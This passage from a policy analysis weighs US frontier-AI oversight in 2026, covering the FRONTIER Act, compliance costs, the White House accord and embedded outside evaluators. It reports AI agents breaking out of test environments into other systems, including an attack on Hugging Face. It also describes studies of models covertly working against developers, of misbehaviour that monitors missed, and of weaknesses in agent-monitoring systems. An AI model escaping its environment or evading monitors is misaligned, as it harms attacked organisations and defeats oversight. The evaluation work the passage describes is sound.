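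Sacks welcomed the cut to 30 days but still opposed a permanent regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. That could easily happen if Congress gave the job to an agency as short of staff as CAISI. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, worries instead that 30 days may be too short for officials and a developer to settle a disagreement and fix any problems found in testing.

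The most measurable harm is to defenders. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first 45 days. If they found them at an even pace, a 30-day delay for review would have postponed the discovery of about 6,700. The delay would have harmed organisations that patch quickly, such as Mozilla, more than open-source projects that already had more reports than they could handle. Officials could avoid much of this harm by letting a few software makers use the model during the review.

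### Compliance costs and new developers

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of pre-release checks much more easily than a start-up can. Thierer similarly warned in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee that small innovators struggle with confusing and costly requirements.

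Studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, support them. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply, so the missing apps were not all worthless. The researchers used a model of the market to estimate that consumers would be 32% worse off in the long run, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

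Venture investment in the EU also fell relative to the US after GDPR took effect. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals for EU companies fell 26.1% relative to those for American companies, and the drop was 30.3% for companies up to three years old. The effect was largest in the first six months. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, later found that American investors had pulled back from the EU, especially from newer companies and those that relied on data.

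These estimates may be too high or too low. The law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so researchers had few unaffected apps to use as a comparison. Some money may also have gone to American companies instead of European ones, which would make the gap between the two larger than Europe's loss. But the effects are big enough that a better comparison probably wouldn't eliminate them.

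GDPR applies to a hobbyist with one app as well as to Google, whereas the FRONTIER Act would exempt any company that has not started training a model above 10^26 operations. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The cost of training is already a much larger obstacle to joining them than paperwork. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and that those for late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion.

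Estimates of compliance costs vary widely. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites figures for the EU's AI Act of up to €400,000 for some types of system, or up to 17% of a system's total cost. For a $300 million training programme, the first figure would be less than 0.2% of the total and the second would be $51 million. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, three years before the act became law, and the cost of paperwork is unlikely to grow in proportion to the cost of a training run. Neither figure includes continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, which would cost more.

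Nuclear licensing shows how much it can cost a company to prove safety in advance. The reactor company NuScale reported in 2020 that it had spent more than $500 million preparing an application for its small reactor design, though some of that probably paid for engineering it needed anyway. The technical review then took more than three years. A similar requirement would keep out nearly every new AI developer, but none of the main bills before Congress would make a company prove a model safe before releasing it.

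Fines under the FRONTIER Act could be a bigger problem for smaller developers than the cost of compliance. At the maximum of $1 million a day, an ordinary violation lasting a year would cost $365 million. Defying a provisional emergency order for its full 45 days, at $10 million a day, would cost $450 million. The table compares these sums with the average yearly AI spending of companies that barely qualify for each tier.

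| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum AI spending over three years | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly average | $333 million | $3.33 billion |
| One ordinary violation lasting a year | 110% of the yearly average | 11% |
| Defying a provisional order for 45 days | 135% | 14% |

The richest companies could easily pay the ordinary fine. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, so $365 million would be about two days' revenue. The same fine could bankrupt a company at the bottom of the lower tier. Courts could impose less than the maximum, but a cautious investor would still consider the worst case. Congress could fix this by setting fines as a share of revenue, as the EU's AI Act partly does.

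New developers might also have trouble finding a verifier. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan newsletter article, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could have the same effect as a ban. Only companies that have spent $10 billion would need a verifier, so a shortage would not affect ordinary start-ups, but it could hurt a challenger that enters the top tier after its rivals have hired the best verifiers.

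Licensing could also create a new industry. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University argues that paid verifiers would attract money and talent to the science of measuring AI risk, which now depends on a few small organisations. Hadfield helped develop the idea of independent verification, so she is not neutral, but demand for a required service usually attracts suppliers.

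The GDPR studies are therefore strong evidence against a law covering every AI company, or every business in the sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors, but weak evidence against duties that begin at $1 billion in spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds often exempt some companies to encourage innovation, but lawmakers have little experience designing them for AI.

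### What security standards achieved on the power grid

Oversight might justify the harm to innovation and competition if it made AI safer. Lyons doubts that it would, because developers can't fully predict how their own models behave, and he warns that a government certificate would give people a false sense of security. The power grid's security standards, which became mandatory in 2008, are the most relevant test of whether oversight works.

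Earlier research summarised in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) found that cybersecurity standards reduced many risks and gave utilities a basic level of security, but that some companies treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Sahin and colleagues also interviewed 22 people who had followed, audited or written the standards. The interviewees described heavy paperwork, inconsistent audits and outdated requirements. They were volunteers who were asked about problems, so their answers show what can go wrong but not how often.

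Nobody seems to have shown that the standards prevented attacks. In *The effect of the NERC CIP standards*, Idaho National Laboratory asked whether any data supported the common assumption that the grid had become more secure, or whether it was "only speculation". An article in Public Utilities Fortnightly, a trade magazine, argued that the wider set of mandatory reliability standards had little measurable effect on outages, but this is weak evidence about hacking, which causes few outages. Successful attacks on the grid are so rare that even a very good standard might not visibly change the figures.

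Basic precautions would still help in AI, since a simple check of the test environments could have prevented several of the summer's break-ins. But requiring thousands of pages of records could do harm if it took engineers away from such checks.

Slow updates would be more damaging for AI than for the grid. In 2019, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* warned that regulators had decided which grid sites must meet the full standards without properly considering a coordinated attack on many smaller sites. A rule to strengthen protections at those smaller sites came in March 2026, more than six years later (Federal Register, 2026). An executive at the body that drafts the standards has said that the grid is changing faster than the standards are, according to the American Public Power Association. An AI standard would last longer if it required a result, such as keeping agents off the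 internet during tests, and let developers choose the method.

### Whether large developers would write the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". In Sacks's view, the company exaggerates AI's dangers to get rules that only it can easily follow. Lyons does not doubt that OpenAI's Sam Altman is sincere about safety, but notes that Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023 and that companies have often sought regulation to limit competition.

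Large developers have tried to influence the law. In September, OpenAI endorsed independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company also wanted mandatory evaluations before a model's release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a spike in the industry's lobbying that quarter. A company seeking protection from competitors would behave this way, but so would one that feared a disaster or wanted to avoid conflicting state laws.

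The content of the proposals is better evidence than the companies' motives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. The thresholds in its policy framework and in the FRONTIER Act support his claim, because they put the heaviest duties on companies like his. The industry is also divided. The trade group NetChoice objects in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the audits in the June draft could expose developers' trade secrets.

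Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, which is more of a worry. Anthropic's draft would leave evaluators unlicensed, and leading companies commented on the White House's secret review framework. The power industry drafts its own grid standards, and Sahin and colleagues found that some requirements suited only part of the industry and that auditors could have conflicts of interest.

Excluding AI companies from rulemaking would create a different problem, because governments would lose the companies' expertise. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, who wants AI companies to be regulated but not to write the regulations. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replies that governments know too little about AI to write workable rules without them. Officials could use companies' knowledge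 more safely if they had skilled testers of their own and published the advice they received.

### Competition with China

Sacks argues that a federal regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". In testimony to a House committee in June, Chilson (2026) cited press reports that Chinese models were catching up with American ones.

Kahn replies that some Chinese rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. He adds that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Neither point fully answers Sacks. China's main AI rules cover services offered to the public, so they may do little to slow the development of a hacking model.

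The size of the possible loss depends on what the government delays. Leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. If every American model came out 30 days later, that lead would shrink by about a month, or 14% to 25%. It would shrink only once, not by another month with each new model, as long as developers kept training the next model during the review.

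A halt to training or internal use would be more serious, because it could set back every later model. The FRONTIER Act would allow such a halt in an emergency. Accidents can also cause these delays without a government order. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

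Evidence from GDPR suggests that investors move their money when one region adds rules. They would find it harder to move money from American AI developers to Chinese ones, because US law already restricts American investment in Chinese AI. Concern about China is therefore a weak argument against a 30-day review or an annual audit, but a much stronger one against an approval process that takes many months.

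### Security research and open-weight models

Chilson and Thierer warn that university laboratories and open-source developers could not survive the delays of an approval system. The closest evidence on how legal risk affects small developers is Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app makers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One respondent had removed several small apps because the legal position was unclear. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

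The FRONTIER Act would put its duties on the companies that train frontier models, and outsiders who look for flaws in those models would not need a licence. It therefore threatens security research much less than the 2015 proposal on hacking tools, which could have covered researchers' emails. The June export order may have done more to discourage research, because it followed a report by Amazon's researchers. Other developers now have a reason to limit outside testing, and researchers have a reason to hesitate before reporting what they find. There is no evidence yet that either has happened.

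Open-weight developers face a different risk. They can't recall published weights, and they might not know in advance what officials would expect them to do about copies that other people had downloaded. This could discourage companies from publishing their most powerful models, which may be a benefit when a model can attack software everywhere. It would be a loss if companies also withheld smaller models, but most of those would probably fall below the compute threshold.

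### Sudden orders and harsher laws

After the June order, some of the firmest opponents of AI licensing called for a new law. Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, predicted that unexplained orders would make companies release new models more slowly, and asked Congress for clear standards and transparent procedures. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that the existing system was in some ways worse than formal licensing, because drug companies know the process they have to follow, while Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Neither article endorses the FRONTIER Act, but both suggest that the government can constrain AI developers even without an AI statute.

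Other evidence also suggests that uncertainty about rules causes delays. The Mercatus Center cited an early 2024 report that 44% of large companies had briefly paused decisions about using AI because they did not know what rules were coming. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner says confusion about the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, delayed some Apple and Google AI features in Europe by up to a year. The piece opposes a similar American bill, and companies in a dispute with regulators have an interest in blaming the law. A year is also far longer than any review in Trump's order.

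A statute would reduce this uncertainty only if its rules were clear, arrived on time and stopped officials from using other powers instead. CIRCIA has faced long delays, and the FRONTIER Act leaves room for export orders, so it is far from certain that a statute would meet these conditions.

Lyons would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits instead. In May, he pointed out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview without any government mandate. That was a fair example of self-restraint, but two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Lawsuits can compensate victims and show companies which mistakes to avoid, but only after the harm is done, and the damages from a large enough attack could exceed what the developer could pay.

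Blocking modest rules may also lead to stricter ones. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the real choice is between careful regulation now and "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation after an attack. The binding pipeline rules that followed the Colonial attack are a good precedent. The summer's break-ins did far less damage, yet within weeks members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence.

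## September to December 2026: voluntary audits under the White House accord

On September 12, while Congress argued over the bills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI developers to cooperate on slowing their progress so that safety work could catch up. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all publicly agreed that day. On September 4, three state legislators had already asked the companies for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

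Amodei's plan started with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access". President Trump wanted no slowdown. He argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". On September 29 he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI of every kind. The accord includes outside evaluators, as Amodei's plan did, but no slowdown.

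### What the six companies promised

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud businesses deliver many frontier models to customers, did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints most of the one-page text, which commits each company to four layers of protection:

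1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems unexpectedly, as several had done that summer.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
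4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, the auditor does not have to judge whether the controls are good enough.

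Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Business Standard points out that the government did not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Auditors report to the board and have no duty to publish their findings or send them to the government. Directors could hold back a dangerous model, but the accord gives no outsider the power to stop its release.

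### Deadlines for hiring auditors

The accord contained no dates. The dates came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). None of them leads CISA or CAISI, and Michael's department is still defending its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around February 1.

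Task force members met the six companies on December 3, and the White House announced the deadlines that evening in a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement the technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

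The deadline for internal teams is easy to meet, since many developers already have safety teams. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for minimum standards, so some auditors may start work before a written standard exists. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline on December 31 and go through all of 2027 without a completed audit.

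### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in outside assessors before the task force set any dates. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit research group, had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

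Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. Those in the lowest of its three tiers investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. Anthropic says it needs to approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. That is a sensible reason to correct factual errors, but approval also lets the company control the conclusions.

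Evaluators had to negotiate for their independence. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter calling for evaluators to have control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

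OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will search the records of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for bad behaviour that the company's own monitors missed.
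- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

All four projects concern how models behave during training and internal use. They could uncover the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, but they do not cover how OpenAI chooses which customers get its least restricted hacking models.

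Several researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees talk to one another. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a leaky test environment might not want to raise it on those terms. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

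OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the new structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. They had worked closely with METR on its review of the Hugging Face attack.

### The comparison with bank examiners

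Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company considers the comparison imperfect. The table shows how the two roles are similar.

| | Examiners at large national banks | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right to examine the bank | By agreement, close to that of risk staff | By agreement, set for each project |
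| Publication | Findings about a bank normally stay confidential | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce faces limits |
| Redaction | The bank cannot edit what the regulator reads | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can ask to cut confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees to the regulator | Donors and public bodies | METR takes no AI-company money; fees for the others are unclear |
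| Power to force a fix | Orders, fines and removal of officers | None | None |

METR can publish what it finds, which bank examiners usually cannot. Examiners don't need publicity because their agency can order a bank to change. METR relies mainly on publicity to put pressure on developers, so every redaction weakens its influence.

Staffing is another difference. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A small team can still do good work on a few chosen questions, but the public should not take its silence on other questions as approval.

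A bank must pay its regulator's fees even if it dislikes a finding. METR instead protects its independence by taking no money from AI companies. It relies on individual donors, philanthropies and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Few organisations could raise that much, and all six companies need auditors by the end of December, so some will probably hire firms that depend on their fees.

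Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company. Its choice of Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, so Faculty could be assessing work in which its parent company has a large stake.

Even a reviewer with independent funding needs the developer's cooperation, unlike a bank examiner, who can inspect a bank without an invitation. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of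 deterring other developers from inviting outsiders after an accident had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

Assessors can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. If an assessor had employee-level access, an intruder who took over their account could learn a lot about unreleased models. Security standards for developers would therefore have to cover assessors too.

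### What inside access has revealed

METR had been investigating Anthropic since August under a separate arrangement, and published its report on November 5. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. At that pace, a yearly audit would cover about as much progress as used to take two years.

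Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful for its conclusions. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the cuts included some key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted, "We redacted a lot." According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

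That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, since faster progress elsewhere could make the risks worse, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from a government examiner with a duty of secrecy. The accord does not provide for such an examiner.

METR's narrower tests may be more useful for preventing break-ins. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Developers can fix weaknesses like these before anyone agrees on how to measure catastrophic risk.

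### Consumer-protection law

Companies that make voluntary promises must still obey consumer-protection law, and the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from people at Anthropic.

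The marketing materials matter because a deception case depends on what a company told its customers. If a developer advertised that outsiders check its safeguards, then denied them access to the evidence, the FTC could argue that it had misled buyers. Such a case could give the accord some indirect legal force. It could also encourage companies to promise less or more vaguely, and it would do little for a hospital attacked with a model the hospital had never bought.

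As FTC chairman, Ferguson is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and as a vice chair of the task force, he works with them to carry out the accord. What he learns in one role may help him in the other, but companies may speak less freely to a task force that includes their investigator. The White House could also press him to go easy on companies it wants to keep ahead of China.

State officials are less exposed to that pressure. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, and California also sued it in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI announced its four assessors the same week and said they supported its commitments under the accord.

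### The antitrust suit and a safety waiver

Companies that work together on safety also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of September 12, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

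The public evidence of an agreement looks thin. Four executives endorsed a general idea on the same day, which falls well short of a plan for who would slow down and by how much. The alleged harm is also harder to show because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than ever in October. The plaintiffs may find more evidence in the companies' private messages if the case reaches discovery.

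Amodei's essay had already asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman thought companies could start without one. Whether they need a waiver probably depends on what they discuss. Sharing a better way to seal a test environment does not deprive customers of anything, but agreeing to release weaker models, or to delay releases, might. A safety motive may not be enough to defend such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would endanger the public.

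The accord falls between these cases, because its signers agreed to meet and set safety standards together. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. A promise by federal officials not to sue would help only partly, since private plaintiffs brought the September case and could bring others. Congress could exempt safety talks from antitrust law, or it could require each developer to meet the same audit rules, so the companies would have less to agree on among themselves.

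### Whether voluntary audits prepare for a law or delay one

Voluntary work has already made outside assessment more practical. In a discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a SecureBio member once complained that the group wanted to test models before release but depended on each company to arrange it. SecureBio now reviews part of Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 covered hacking and deception.

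METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. METR (2026) expected, in its review of the February report, that Anthropic would change the public version in ways the two had discussed. Meanwhile, states have begun to legislate on audits. Illinois requires them, and in October California created a process for validating AI auditors. Lawmakers writing such rules can now study real contracts and learn which kinds of access produced useful results.

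The companies' record of keeping promises is less encouraging. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Under later pledges made at an international summit, developers were to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", which allowed them to do almost nothing.

Anthropic made a more precise promise in September 2023. Its safety policy sorts models into risk levels, and the company said it would define level 4 before it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025 without having fully defined level 4. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and that the current one defines the abilities that would trigger level 4. But the current policy lacked the detailed warning tests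 that the company had originally promised. Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" shrank faster, in about two months.

These cases show that a company can rewrite such a promise when it becomes inconvenient, and that the public may learn of the change only if a journalist or former employee notices. There are too few cases to show how often companies break these promises. Audits under the accord have the same weakness. The accord also does not bind developers that never signed it, which may be the least willing to let auditors in.

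There is less evidence that the accord has delayed a law. The dispute between the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had other causes, and Trump opposed new rules before he signed the accord. The signers also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the accord gives opponents of legislation a new argument for waiting, and they could use it for years if nobody sets a date for judging the results.

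The new Congress will convene in January, as the companies' deadlines pass and the task force finishes its report. Members could ask for the auditors' contracts and first findings, but the accord does not require the companies to provide them. Members could also write METR's terms at Anthropic into law, including broad access with listed exceptions, no company veto, and redactions that the assessor can contest. The law would also have to give an official the right to read the redacted passages and the power to order a fix.
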